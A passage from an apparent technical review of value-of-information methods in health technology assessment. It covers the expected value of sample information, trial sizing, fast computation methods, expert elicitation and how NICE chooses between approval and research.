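Doubling the time horizon from five to ten years slightly less than doubles the value if results are immediate, but multiplies it by more than five if results take four years. A £2 million trial could not be justified with the five-year horizon but is plausible with the ten-year one, and both horizons are so common that neither would look odd to a reader.

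The same thing happens in real analyses. *An economic evaluation of adaptive e-learning devices to promote weight loss* estimated that a further trial could be worth at most £37 million to £170 million, depending on the cost-effectiveness threshold. It also reported that the range fell to between £8 million and £36 million with a two-year horizon, so readers can judge how much the horizon matters.

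A reviewer should ask for the number of patients in each year, with existing and new patients shown separately, and the likely date of the results. The analyst should also say what is known about patents, drugs in development and trials under way, and should repeat the calculation for several horizons. Koffijberg and colleagues suggest that standard horizons would at least make studies easier to compare. Without them, a funder that ranks two proposals by their value in pounds may put one first only because its analyst assumed a longer horizon.

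Averaging over an uncertain horizon is useful but can hide how much the value depends on the horizon. If the horizon in the example is equally likely to be 5 or 15 years, and the results take four years, the value is either 25 or 235 QALYs. The average is 130 QALYs, close to the 139 from a fixed ten-year horizon.

Working backwards from the cost of the study may be more helpful. In the example, with a four-year wait, even perfect information would be worth £2 million only if the decision stayed open for at least eight years. Clinicians, and anyone who knows what competing companies are developing, can judge whether eight years is realistic much more easily than they can say what the right horizon is.

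## Valuing a particular study before it is run

A funder has to choose between proposals, such as a trial of 400 patients and one of 1,600, that would each leave some doubt about the treatment. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from a study of a given design and size. Multiplying it by the discounted number of patients gives the population EVSI, and subtracting the full cost of the study gives the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS). A study is worth running if its ENBS is above zero, and the best design is the one with the highest ENBS.

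### From simulated results to an expected gain

EVSI = E over X [max over options of E(net benefit, given X)] − max over options of E[net benefit]

X stands for the study's results. Nobody has them yet, so the analyst simulates them:

1. Take one run of the probabilistic analysis and treat its inputs as the truth.
2. Simulate the data that the study would produce if those inputs were true, including the play of chance.
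3. Combine the simulated data with the existing evidence, as the payer would after a real study.
4. Recalculate the average net benefit of each option and record the highest.
5. Repeat for thousands of runs, average the recorded values, and subtract what the best option offers on present evidence.

The formula for the EVSI is the same as for the EVPPI, except that the payer learns a noisy estimate of an input instead of its true value. A study's EVSI therefore can't exceed the EVPPI of the inputs it measures.

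### A worked example

Suppose a payer's best estimate is that a new treatment has an average net benefit of £200 per patient compared with current care. The payer's uncertainty about this average follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of £1,000. Individual patients vary much more, with a standard deviation of £10,000 in each arm of a trial. A payer deciding now would adopt the treatment. The EVPI is about £307 per patient.

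A trial with 200 patients per arm would measure the difference between the arms with a standard error of £1,000 (the square root of 2 × 10,000² / 200). That equals the payer's present uncertainty, so the trial and the existing evidence get equal weight, and the updated estimate is halfway between £200 and the trial's result. If the trial finds the new treatment £1,000 worse than current care, the updated estimate is −£400, so the payer goes back to current care and saves an expected £400 per patient. If the trial finds it only £100 worse, the updated estimate is +£50, so the payer stays with the new treatment and the trial produces no gain.

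The decision changes only if the result is below −£200, which has a 39% chance. The average saving in those cases is about £497, so the EVSI is 39% of £497, or £193 per patient.

For n patients per arm, the general formula is:

EVSI = s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s), where s = £1,000 × √(n / (n + 200))

Here m is the present estimate of £200, and s measures how far the trial is likely to move it. φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ(−m/s) is the probability that the trial reverses the decision. The 200 inside the square root is there because the existing evidence is equivalent to a trial with 200 patients per arm. As n grows, s approaches £1,000 and the EVSI approaches the EVPI.

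The ENBS calculation uses the 2,000 patients a year, ten-year horizon and four-year wait from the earlier two-state example, which give 9,287 discounted patients. (Counterpulsation's EVPI is also 9,287 QALYs, by coincidence.) The trial costs £0.5 million plus £1,500 per participant.

| Patients per arm | EVSI per patient | Population EVSI | Cost of trial | ENBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | £96 | £0.89m | £0.65m | +£0.24m |
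| 100 | £144 | £1.34m | £0.80m | +£0.54m |
| 200 | £193 | £1.80m | £1.10m | +£0.70m |
| 400 | £235 | £2.19m | £1.70m | +£0.49m |
| 800 | £266 | £2.47m | £2.90m | −£0.43m |

Increasing the trial from 200 to 800 patients per arm adds about £0.7 million of value and £1.8 million of cost, so the larger trial is worse than the smaller one. It is also worse than running no trial. The best size is about 210 patients per arm, but any size between 150 and 250 has a net value within £40,000 of the maximum.

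### Why a power calculation gives a different size

Most researchers choose the size of a randomised trial with a power calculation. They pick the smallest difference they would consider important, then recruit enough patients to have a good chance, often 80%, of finding a statistically significant result if the difference is real. Kunst, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Computing the expected value of sample information efficiently*, object that this method leaves out the opportunity cost of research. A large, expensive trial can meet the power requirement even if society would gain very little from its result.

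In the worked example, a trial with 80% power to detect a £1,000 difference at the usual 5% significance level needs about 1,570 patients per arm. It would cost £5.2 million and produce £2.6 million of value. The trial with 200 per arm has only a 17% chance of detecting the same difference, so a conventional reviewer would probably call it far too small, yet it is close to the best available. Real power calculations usually concern a clinical outcome, which tends to be less noisy than net benefit, so the two approaches need not give such different sample sizes.

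A power calculation does not use the number of future patients, but that number can reverse the ranking by ENBS. With ten times as many future patients, the trial with 800 per arm would be worth £21.8 million after costs, and the trial with 200 per arm would be worth £16.9 million.

One argument for power calculations is that clinicians may well refuse to drop a treatment when the trial's own result is far from significant. The EVSI calculation assumes that the payer and its doctors will act on the updated average anyway. If they don't, the small trial is worth less than the table shows.

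### Making the calculation feasible

The normal example has a formula because it has one uncertain quantity and two options, but most health economic models have no such formula. The direct method for them is nested simulation, as for the EVPPI, except that each pass of the outer loop simulates a set of study results and the inner loop reruns the model with inputs updated on those results. In *Fast efficient computation of expected value of sample information*, Strong, Brennan and Oakley (2013) attributed the small number of published EVSI analyses to the computation this requires. Researchers have since developed four main alternatives.

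The regression method extends the curve-fitting approach used for the EVPPI. For each existing model run, the analyst simulates one set of study results and summarizes it using the figures a trial report would give, such as a mean difference. The analyst then fits the curve to these summaries instead of to the input itself. The method depends on choosing the right summary and getting a good fit, which becomes difficult with more than five or six study outcomes.

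Importance sampling also reuses the existing runs. For each simulated set of results, it gives more weight to the runs whose inputs were more likely to produce those results, then takes a weighted average of net benefit. The analyst has to write down the likelihood, which is the exact probability of the data given the inputs. In a large study, that probability is tiny for almost every run, so few runs carry any weight and the estimate can fail.

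Moment matching still uses nested simulation, but for only 30 to 50 sets of results, which is enough to estimate how much of the variation in net benefit the study would resolve. The analyst then rescales the values already calculated for the EVPPI so that their spread matches this estimate. Kunst and colleagues warn that the method is unreliable for studies of fewer than ten people, and say it works best when the inputs under study account for over 40% of the EVPI.

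The fourth method, Gaussian approximation, expresses the existing evidence on each input as an equivalent number of patients and narrows the input's distribution accordingly. The worked example used the same reasoning, with existing evidence equivalent to 200 patients per arm. Li, Jalal and Heath found that the standard version can be biased when a model is highly nonlinear, and developed a two-step correction.

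Heath, Kunst and colleagues (2019), in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice*, tested the four methods on three models. The first compared chemotherapy treatments, with a trial recording six outcomes. The second was a model of chronic pain in which only 68.7% of participants returned their questionnaires, and the third concerned screening for colorectal cancer. These were the computing times:

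| Model | Nested simulation | Regression | Importance sampling | Gaussian approximation | Moment matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 42 days | 6 minutes | 4 minutes | 7 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Chronic pain | 155 days | 12 minutes | 86 minutes | 22 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Colorectal screening | not attempted | 27 minutes | 91 minutes | 7 minutes | 8 hours |

Moment matching was the fastest method on the first two models and by far the slowest on the third, because it required rerunning a slow model 250,000 times. Importance sampling looks better in the table than it should, because it used fewer runs in every case.

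All four methods gave estimates close to those from nested simulation in the first two tests. In the chemotherapy test, only moment matching's range of estimates included the nested figure, but its estimates varied more than the others. Importance sampling gave a wrong answer for a colorectal study of 1,500 people. The regression method gave a wrong answer in the chronic pain test when the analysts summarised the quality-of-life scores by their ordinary mean and variance rather than by geometric means. That mistake would be easy to make and hard to notice without another estimate to check against.

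The team included developers of the methods, who presumably applied them with more skill than most analysts would. For the colorectal model, the only evidence that the methods were accurate is that they mostly agreed with one another. Heath and colleagues also caution that a small error per patient can matter when a disease is common. An error of £10 per patient changes the ENBS by about £93,000 in the worked example, but by £10 million if a million patients are affected.

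### Guidance and software since 2020

ISPOR (2020) formed its task force on value of information to make the method more accessible, and published two good-practice reports that year. The first, by Fenwick and colleagues, is for people who decide whether to adopt treatments or fund research, and describes the steps for carrying out and interpreting an analysis. The second, by Rothery and colleagues, covers how to compute the EVPI, EVPPI, EVSI and ENBS and the software for doing so. Both include recommendations for people who plan, carry out or review these analyses.

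Kunst and colleagues followed with step-by-step instructions for the four fast methods. An analyst needs at least one of three skills (flexible regression, Bayesian modelling and writing likelihoods), and no method requires all three. The regression method is the easiest to start using. Its developers' free web tool, the Sheffield Accelerated Value of Information application (SAVI), accepts a spreadsheet of model runs with the simulated study results added as extra columns.

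Later work has widened the range of problems analysts can handle. The air pollution tutorial by Jackson and colleagues came with a general-purpose package for the statistical language R. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* (Vervaart, Strong and colleagues, 2021) covers survival data from a trial that is already under way, a common situation for a payer considering a new cancer drug. A 28-item reporting checklist, CHEERS-VOI, is now also available.

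Easier computation has not made EVSI common. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies*, a systematic review from February 2026, found only three published value-of-information analyses of any kind for those treatments. One of them assessed a leukaemia therapy for about six Irish children a year and calculated the EVPI and EVPPI. Its EVPI of €314,455 would cover little of the cost of a trial, although it rose to about €1.15 million when the analysts varied the cost of the therapy.

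### Twenty-four versions of one trial

Breeze, Pidd and colleagues (2025) compared real study designs in *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective*. They studied Supporting Weight Management (SWiM), an online self-help programme for people who have just finished a weight-loss course and are likely to regain the weight. It costs about £221 per person. A small feasibility study had followed people for only six months, so four experts supplied probability distributions for the effect after one and two years.

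The proposed trials had 500 or 2,000 participants, lasted one or two years, and recruited from one of five NHS weight services or from all five. These options combine to give 24 designs, costing between £1.5 million and £2.6 million. Breeze and colleagues used SAVI to apply the regression method to 3,000 runs of a model, each simulating 50,000 people.

| Participants recruited from | People eligible each year | EVSI per person | ENBS across the four designs |
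|---|---|---|---|
| All services | 89,742 | £12 to £20 | +£7.9m to +£13.2m |
| Diabetes prevention | 53,000 | £22 to £29 | +£8.6m to +£10.8m |
| Behavioural weight management | 18,323 | £12 to £21 | +£0.4m to +£0.7m |
| Digital weight management | 14,268 | £7 to £14 | −£0.8m to −£0.6m |
| Specialist weight management | 5,446 | £8 to £16 | −£1.8m to −£1.2m |
| Diabetes remission | 960 | £12 to £20 | −£2.4m to −£1.4m |

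Half of the designs were worth their cost, and the best was the two-year trial of 2,000 people from all services. Population size explains most of the ranking, but the value of research per person also varied between services. Research was worth least per person after the digital service, where SWiM had its highest expected net benefit, because SWiM was already 80% likely to be cost-effective there. It was worth most after diabetes prevention, where that probability was only 65%.

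For the behavioural group, the larger two-year trial was worth slightly less than the smaller one (£677,902 against £690,888) because the extra 1,500 participants cost £569,500 but added only £556,514 of value.

However, these figures ignore the time trials take to report. Breeze and colleagues multiplied every EVSI by the same ten years of patients, starting when the trial is commissioned. If the one-year trials instead report after three years and the two-year trials after four, to allow for recruitment and analysis, the best design's ENBS falls from £13.2 million to about £6.3 million, roughly level with the one-year trial of the same size. All four designs for the behavioural group then have a negative ENBS. A large trial across all services still looks worthwhile, but the case for a second year of follow-up is much weaker.

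### Other ways to get the answer wrong

Ignoring delay has the same effect in the worked example. The trial with 800 patients per arm would appear to gain £1.5 million if its results arrived at once, but it loses £0.4 million if they take four years. Koffijberg and colleagues counted 16 choices by analysts that can change a value-of-information result, and several of the others are as easy to overlook as delay.

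If 30% of participants drop out of the trial with 200 per arm, it yields only as much information as a trial with 140 per arm but may still cost the same, and its ENBS falls from £0.70 million to £0.46 million. Breeze and colleagues allowed for a 30% loss but treated it as random. People who regain weight may be more likely to stop attending weigh-ins. In that case the trial would be biased as well as smaller, and a standard EVSI calculation would overstate its value. An analyst who suspects bias can build it into the simulated data, as Jackson and colleagues show in a tutorial that compares the value of biased and unbiased evidence.

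Doctors may not follow the evidence either. If the trial favours current care but half of doctors keep using the new treatment, the EVSI is halved and the trial with 200 per arm no longer covers its cost. *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation* (2021) offers a way to adjust the EVSI for this.

Finally, a trial's budget leaves out the health that some participants are expected to lose. Half of them receive current care, which the payer expects to be £200 worse for each person. The total loss is £40,000 in the trial with 200 per arm and £160,000 in the trial with 800. These sums are small, but they cover the whole loss only if everyone outside the trial gets the new treatment in the meantime. If the payer withheld it from other patients until the results arrived, the expected loss over four years would be about £1.5 million, more than twice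 what the best trial is worth.

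## Model choice and expert judgment as limits on the estimates

The EVPI measures only the uncertainty that the analyst puts into the model. If the analyst's distributions are too narrow, or if every run rests on the same wrong assumption, the EVPI will usually be too low and a worthwhile study can look like a waste of money.

The earlier trial example shows how strong this effect is. The new treatment had an average net benefit of £200 per patient, and a trial could inform the care of 9,287 discounted patients. The table keeps that average fixed and changes only how sure the analyst is of it:

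| Standard deviation of the average | Chance that adopting is wrong | EVPI per patient | EVPI for all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 42% | £307 | £2.85m |
| £500 | 34% | £115 | £1.07m |
| £200 | 16% | £17 | £0.15m |
| £100 | 2% | £0.85 | £0.01m |

The smallest trial in that example cost £0.65 million, so an analyst who chose a standard deviation of £200 would rule out every trial. The model runs come from the analyst's own distributions, so they can't show whether £200 or £1,000 is right.

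Quality of life improves in the first year in every run of the model of counterpulsation, the angina treatment. Only one trial supported that improvement, but the EVPI of 9,287 QALYs does not account for the possibility that the improvement was not real.

Claxton and colleagues point out that checking whether a model's uncertainty is credible takes more work than checking its central estimate. This matters most when a company builds the model, since one that wants unconditional approval has a reason to prefer narrow distributions. Distributions that are too wide cause the opposite problem and can make a pointless study look valuable.

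### Four ways to handle doubt about the model

Analysts have to decide which trials are relevant, how to extend a survival curve beyond the data, and whether similar drugs share a single effect. Ordinary probabilistic analysis varies the inputs but leaves these choices fixed.

The simplest response is to run the model separately under each assumption and show the committee all the results. The analyst then doesn't have to assign probabilities to the scenarios, but the committee still has to make one decision. If the committee picks the most credible scenario and uses its EVPI, it treats the others as having zero probability.

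Model averaging gives each scenario a probability and combines the runs in those proportions, so a scenario with a probability of 0.3 supplies 3,000 of 10,000 runs. This assumes that at least one of the listed scenarios is close to the truth and that somebody can defend the probabilities. Statisticians can base the probabilities on how well each scenario fits the data, but two survival curves that fit a two-year trial equally well may be far apart by year ten. The committee can supply the probabilities instead, or look at results for a range of them. Claxton and colleagues suggest that it might do this during its meeting, using software that recalculates the results immediately.

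A third approach turns the disputed assumption into a new input. For example, if the dispute is whether a benefit lasts one year or for life, the analyst can add a probability that the benefit continues each year. A probability of 0 gives the one-year benefit, 1 gives the lifelong benefit, and values in between cover intermediate cases. This approach assumes that one or a few quantities can span the alternatives and that there is some basis for their distributions.

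Mark Strong and Jeremy Oakley, who also helped develop the fast method for the EVPPI, proposed adding a discrepancy term:

True net benefit = model output at the true inputs + discrepancy

The discrepancy is the error that would remain in the model's output if every input were correct. The analyst gives it a probability distribution, often using separate terms for separate parts of the model because the likely size of an error is easier to judge at that level. The method does not require a list of alternative models, but it does require someone to judge how wrong the current one might be.

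Suppose the analyst whose estimate has a standard deviation of £200 adds a discrepancy term with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of £500. This raises the combined standard deviation to £539 and the EVPI from £17 to £129 per patient. A trial that measured net benefit directly could capture some of that value. A study of one input could not reduce the discrepancy, so the money might be better spent on improving the model first.

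### Three scenarios for counterpulsation

Claxton and colleagues tested three possibilities for how long counterpulsation's benefit lasts, at a threshold of £20,000 per QALY:

| How long the benefit lasts | Weight | Cost per QALY | Net gain from approval (QALYs) | Probability that approval is right | EVPI within the scenario (QALYs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.243 | £65,292 | −29,889 | 0.0005 | 1.4 |
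| Four years | 0.404 | £26,531 | −10,911 | 0.226 | 3,228 |
| For life | 0.353 | £5,767 | +119,243 | 0.965 | 394 |

A committee that assumed the benefit of counterpulsation lasts only one year would reject the treatment and see no reason for research, but if it assumed the benefit lasts for life, it would approve the treatment with almost as much confidence.

The weighted average of the last column is 1,442 QALYs. Pooling the runs from all three scenarios in one calculation, in proportion to the scenarios' weights, gives 13,081 QALYs, about nine times as much.

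The simple average is too low because each scenario's EVPI starts from the best decision for that scenario. It assumes that the payer rejects counterpulsation if the benefit lasts one or four years and approves it if the benefit lasts for life, as though the payer already knew which was true. In reality the payer has to choose once. With these weights approval has the higher average, but it is usually a mistake if the benefit lasts only one year or four. The expected loss from not knowing the scenario is:

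0.243 × 29,889 + 0.404 × 10,911 ≈ 11,670 QALYs

Adding the 1,442 QALYs of uncertainty within the scenarios gives about 13,110, close to the simulated 13,081. Claxton and colleagues also report 14,146 for the same weights, but that does not match this sum.

The same calculation works for any set of scenarios. The overall EVPI is the average EVPI within the scenarios plus the value of learning which scenario is true. Because that value cannot be negative, the average alone cannot be too high, although Claxton and colleagues warn of errors in both directions. The average alone is correct only if the same option is best in every scenario. It was nearly right for clopidogrel, where the alternative scenario assumed an effect that varied with the length of treatment, and generally too low for the psoriatic arthritis drugs.

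A small amount of doubt about how long a benefit lasts can greatly increase the EVPI. If a committee were certain that counterpulsation's benefit lasted four years, the EVPI would be 3,228 QALYs. If it were 80% sure and split the remaining 20% equally between one year and life, the EVPI would be 14,369 QALYs. The simple average would fall to 2,622 QALYs instead of rising.

Uncertainty about which version of a model is right can also make research on its inputs more valuable, even when that research does not resolve the uncertainty. Claxton and colleagues give an invented example with two equally likely versions. Learning the inputs is worth 1,125 QALYs if the payer knows the first version is right and 1,250 if it knows the second is, but 1,313 if it does not know which is right.

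### Why the full distribution gave another answer

The main analysis of counterpulsation used the experts' yearly probabilities directly, as added inputs, instead of the three scenarios, and gave the EVPI of 9,287 QALYs. This is a better estimate than 13,081 because it allows for every duration between the extremes and because the scenario weights look wrong.

On average, the experts put the probability that a patient's benefit would continue at 0.757 for the second year, 0.742 for the third and 0.719 for the fourth. The weight of 0.243 on a one-year benefit is therefore the share of patients who lose the benefit in the second year. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.404, the share who keep it through the fourth year. The remaining 0.353 is the share who lose it in the third or fourth year, yet the analysts used it as the weight on a lifelong benefit. At the experts' average probabilities,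 only about 6% of surviving patients would still benefit after ten years.

The weights also mix variation between patients with uncertainty about the treatment. A quarter of patients losing their benefit in the second year is different from a one-in-four chance that all patients will lose it.

Besides the EVPI, these choices changed the expected gain from approval and the research priorities. With the scenario weights, approving counterpulsation gains about 30,400 QALYs on average, compared with 1,405 in the main analysis. The scenario analysis favours a long trial, because most of the value comes from learning how long the benefit lasts. In the main analysis, learning the duration is worth only 2,709 QALYs, far less than learning the first-year improvement, so a short trial is preferable. A funder could have paid for the wrong trial because of how analysts represented the same five experts'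 answers.

### From an expert's opinion to a distribution

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for turning experts' judgments into probability distributions. Informal judgment is very common in HTA. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2022) cites a review that found expert judgment in 23 of 25 company submissions to NICE.

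The same team had published a full protocol for HTA a year earlier, in *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021). They started from 16 existing guidelines. None was specific to health-care decisions, and the guidelines were fully consistent with one another on only a few points.

One point of agreement was to use between five and ten experts. The protocol favours subject knowledge over statistical training. For counterpulsation, the analysts tested their questions on one expert and then identified seven people with experience of the treatment in Britain, of whom five completed the exercise. Clinicians who provide a treatment know it well but may overrate it, which is a reason to include some who do not use it.

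Experts need some training in how to express uncertainty as probabilities. Bojke and colleagues found conflicting evidence on whether training and warnings about bias make answers less biased. They found more consistent support for giving experts feedback, asking them to consider more information, and removing unnecessary anchors, which are numbers in a question that pull answers towards them.

Questions should concern things that experts could observe. A cardiologist can say how many of 100 patients who feel better after one year would still feel better after two, but would probably struggle to give a parameter of a survival curve. There are two common ways to record the uncertainty in the answer:

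- With quantiles, the expert first gives a median, the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. The expert then gives the values that divide each half in two.
- With a histogram, the expert spreads a fixed number of tokens across ranges of possible values. The counterpulsation experts each placed 20 crosses on a chart, so 12 crosses between 70% and 80% would mean a 60% chance that the true figure was in that range.

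Some guidelines advise against asking for a confidence interval in a single step, because people then concentrate on a few possibilities that come easily to mind. It is better to ask for the lower limit, upper limit and median separately.

The analyst fits a smooth curve to each set of answers and shows it to the expert, who can correct it. Experts should also give their reasons, so that a committee can see whether a disagreement comes from different evidence or from different readings of the same evidence.

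Finally, the analyst combines the experts' distributions. The protocol recommends collecting individual judgments first and not relying on consensus alone, although group discussion may be necessary when few experts are available. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a widely used guideline, experts discuss their individual judgments and agree on one distribution. Cooke's classical method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. The counterpulsation analysts averaged the five distributions with equal weights and fitted a standard curve to the result.

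### How much the pooling rule matters

Suppose two experts assess the treatment in the trial example. Expert A estimates its net benefit at about £600 per patient, and expert B at about −£200. Each expresses their uncertainty as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of £200.

| Pooling rule | Average net benefit | Decision | EVPI per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities, equal weights | £200 | Adopt | £108 |
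| Average the quantiles, equal weights | £200 | Adopt | £17 |
| Average the probabilities, 80% weight on A | £440 | Adopt | £43 |
| Average the probabilities, 80% weight on B | −£40 | Reject | £133 |

The first two rules treat the experts equally and give the same average, but the EVPI differs by a factor of six. Averaging the probabilities keeps both opinions, so the combined distribution has one peak near £600 and another near −£200. Averaging the quantiles (the two medians, the two upper quartiles and so on) gives a single peak at £200, a value that neither expert thought likely.

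For 9,287 patients, the first rule gives an EVPI of about £1 million and the second about £150,000, so the choice of rule could determine whether a trial goes ahead. Averaging the probabilities seems the better default here, because a trial might settle the experts' disagreement. Weighting experts by their performance on test questions could work better if those questions predict who is right about the treatment, but good test questions are hard to find for a new drug.

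### How accurate are the experts?

An expert is well calibrated if events they give an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. Calibration is hard to measure in HTA because the true answer may take decades to appear, and the payer may never collect it.

Bojke and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by having every participant learn about an imaginary treatment from the results of simulated patients. The researchers could then calculate what a perfect reasoner would have believed and compare it with the average and spread of each participant's answer. This tests how well people report what they have seen, but a clinician who does that perfectly may still be wrong about what happens to patients in ten years.

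The team searched the literature on five topics, including how to select experts and how to assess their accuracy. It found very little empirical support for any particular method, and none of the evidence focused on health-care decisions, so the protocol leaves many choices open.

A few clinical trials offer a more direct test. In 1992 a small Scottish trial called GREAT found that giving heart attack patients a clot-dissolving drug at home, instead of later in hospital, roughly halved deaths. Stuart Pocock and David Spiegelhalter compared this with the opinion of a senior cardiologist, who knew of other trials and thought a reduction of 15% to 20% more plausible. A later analysis of six trials found that the odds of death fell by about 17%.

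Clinicians had a more mixed record with CHART, an intensive radiotherapy schedule that British researchers tested in two trials in the 1990s. The clinicians expected it to improve outcomes in both. Patients with lung cancer did live longer, but the trial in head and neck cancer found no clear survival benefit. These cases are far too few to show how well calibrated clinicians are, and the cardiologist had relevant trial results to draw on.

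### Elicitation or a silent assumption

The best argument for expert elicitation is that an analyst needs a value for every input in a model, even if no one has measured it. An analyst who extrapolates a one-year benefit over a patient's lifetime is also making a judgment, but without giving a range and often without giving a reason. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols for Healthcare Decision* (Soares, Colson and Bojke, 2024) describes structured elicitation as a valuable tool because the evidence for regulators and payers may be uncertain, incomplete or absent.

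A distribution is also easier to challenge and replace than a hidden assumption. Once an expert's belief is an input, the analyst can calculate its EVPPI and see whether better data would be worth collecting. Jackson and colleagues did a similar analysis of a model of HIV prevalence in London that combined surveys, registers and expert beliefs. They worked out which inputs contributed most to the uncertainty and how much the estimates would improve with more data.

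Expert elicitation is least reliable when other evidence is scarce, which is also when payers most need it. If only one trial exists, all the experts have probably read it, so similar answers from five experts may reflect only one piece of evidence. If the model also uses that trial's results directly, the analyst may count the same data twice. Elicitation is even less reliable when nobody has observed the outcome, as when experts estimate the probability of catastrophic harm from AI.

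The counterpulsation decision depended on small differences in what the experts believed. They gave an average probability of 76% that the benefit would continue through the second year. At 71%, with everything else unchanged, the treatment would not have been cost-effective at £20,000 per QALY. Five people's judgments, made without trial data beyond 12 months, are unlikely to have been accurate to within five percentage points.

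The EVPI partly allows for this, because the experts' distributions were wide. But if experts are overconfident, the calculation undervalues the study that would show they were wrong. A payer should therefore be reluctant to cancel a trial just because a few experts agree, unless those experts have followed enough comparable patients for long enough to know.

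## Choosing between approval, approval with research, use only in research and rejection

A payer that has estimated the value of a treatment and of further research must still decide what doctors may prescribe in the meantime. In *The irrelevance of inference*, Claxton (1999) proposed that the payer should adopt the option with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not its advantage is statistically significant.

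*Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* (2020) points out that waiting for significance means losing expected benefits, which analysts can measure in money or in health. In the earlier trial example, the average net benefit of £200 per patient would have to be nearly £2,000 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A payer that insisted on significance would give up an expected £3.3 million over ten years.

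*Smaller clinical trials for decision making* tested the idea on a real trial of an intervention that saved money and improved health. As the analysts reduced the number of participants, the clinical result became more likely to lose statistical significance, but the intervention still had a high probability of being worth adopting. This was only one trial, and its economic result was clear. A smaller sample would matter more where the economic result was close.

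### Should a payer be more cautious?

NICE did not fully accept this rule. In its methods manual, it once told committees to be more cautious about recommending a treatment when they were less certain of its cost per QALY. Barnsley, Cubi-Molla and colleagues (2016), in *Uncertainty and Risk in HTA Decision Making*, interviewed former NICE decision-makers and found them very concerned about uncertainty, though they disagreed about which kinds mattered most.

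Barnsley and colleagues found little justification for that caution. The NHS makes many decisions, most of them small relative to its budget, so it can pool the risks as an insurer does. A group of cancer drug companies, which benefit when committees are less cautious, commissioned the paper, but its reasoning does not depend on who paid for it.

Pooling cancels out only random errors. If companies tend to choose assumptions that favour their own drugs, the errors all point the same way. Barnsley and colleagues therefore advise committees to allow for likely bias when choosing the most plausible cost per QALY.

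Significance tests may also be useful before the comparison begins. *Decision curve analysis*, which is about evaluating prediction models, argues that they help analysts decide which options are reasonable enough to compare. Otherwise, a model built on random noise can appear to have a net benefit. This concern about weak evidence is fair, but it does not justify rejecting the better of two credible treatments just because the difference between them is not significant.

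### When approval changes what happens next

The 1999 rule works if the payer can adopt a treatment now, study it at the same time and drop it later at no cost. Often it can't, because approval stops the research or commits money that the payer can't get back. In those cases, waiting has an option value, the benefit of being able to choose later with better information. Chalkidou, Lord and colleagues (2008), in *Evidence-based decision making*, argued that if this option value makes up for the losses from delay, a payer should fund the treatment only in research.

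Suppose, in the earlier example, that patients would refuse to join the 200-per-arm trial once they could get the treatment outside it. Withholding the treatment until the results arrived would cost about £1.5 million, more than the £0.70 million the trial was worth, so the payer should approve the treatment and give up the trial.

If the average net benefit were £50 instead of £200, withholding the treatment would cost only about £0.4 million. The trial would be worth more, about £1.3 million, because the payer would be less sure it had chosen correctly. Use only in research would then be the better choice, even though the payer would adopt the treatment under the 1999 rule alone.

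### The seven questions

In their 2012 report, Claxton and colleagues turned these trade-offs into a checklist of seven questions for NICE committees:

1. Is the treatment cost-effective? The committee estimates the average net health effect across everyone who would receive it. Neither answer settles the recommendation.
2. Are there significant irrecoverable costs? Examples are machines, buildings and staff training. Money spent on a patient years before the health gains arrive can also count, if doctors could have postponed the treatment. These costs affect the decision only if the recommendation might later change.
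3. Does more research seem worthwhile? The committee compares the EVPI with the likely cost of a study. If the answer is no and there are no significant irrecoverable costs, it can approve or reject the treatment at once. Omalizumab for children with asthma fails at this point.
4. Can the research go ahead if the NHS approves the treatment? A randomised trial often can't, but a study of patient records usually can. If the treatment is not cost-effective, the committee asks instead whether the research can go ahead without approval. It usually can, although some rare side effects appear only after many people have used a treatment.
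5. Will other uncertainties resolve over time? A patent may expire, a rival may arrive, or a trial already under way may report.
6. Are the benefits of research greater than its costs? The committee returns to the third question with more realistic assumptions about whether anyone will run the study, when it will report and how much doubt it will remove.
7. Are the benefits of approval greater than its costs? The benefit is the health that current patients gain from early access. The costs are any evidence that approval would prevent and any irrecoverable costs.

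The possible answers form 35 paths to a recommendation. These are the main ones:

| Recommendation | If the treatment looks cost-effective | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Research is not worthwhile, or approval would prevent it but early access is worth more | Never |
| Approval with research | Research is worthwhile and can follow approval, and irrecoverable costs do not outweigh early access | Worthwhile research needs approval, and is worth more than the health lost by using the treatment |
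| Only in research | Approval would prevent research that is worth more than early access, or irrecoverable costs make it better to wait for the results | Research is worthwhile and can go ahead without approval |
| Rejection | Research is not worthwhile, but irrecoverable costs make it better to wait for another event, such as a price fall | Research is not worthwhile, or needs approval and is worth less than the health lost |

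Cost-effectiveness is therefore necessary for outright approval but does not guarantee it. A treatment that looks cost-effective can even be rejected. For example, the NHS might sensibly put off buying an expensive machine if a better one could arrive next year.

Most decisions would not need all seven answers. If there are no significant irrecoverable costs, only four of the 12 possible paths reach the last question. *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the work, suggested that committees could routinely answer the first five questions and go on to the last two only if a draft recommendation called for research.

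NICE cannot easily answer the sixth question alone, because it has no research budget and a funder may have better uses for its money than the study NICE wants. Claxton and colleagues suggested a separate research advisory committee, which would judge, before NICE made its final recommendation, whether the study was ethical, feasible and likely to be funded.

### Clopidogrel and the three-year limit

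Clopidogrel looked cost-effective in 2004, but a randomised trial of its effect on deaths would be unlikely to succeed once every patient could get the drug.

An average patient's health gains took five years to make up for the drug's cost, but the drug had no significant irrecoverable costs because doctors can't postpone the treatment until a trial reports.

That left a choice between early access and better evidence. Claxton and colleagues allowed for a £10 million trial and a fall in the drug's price when its patent expired in year seven. They found that restricting clopidogrel to research was better than approving it only if the trial reported within about three years. The totals they published for two possible reporting dates show why:

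| Effect over ten years, in QALYs | Results after two years | Results after seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the evidence, if research could follow approval | +2,808 | +175 |
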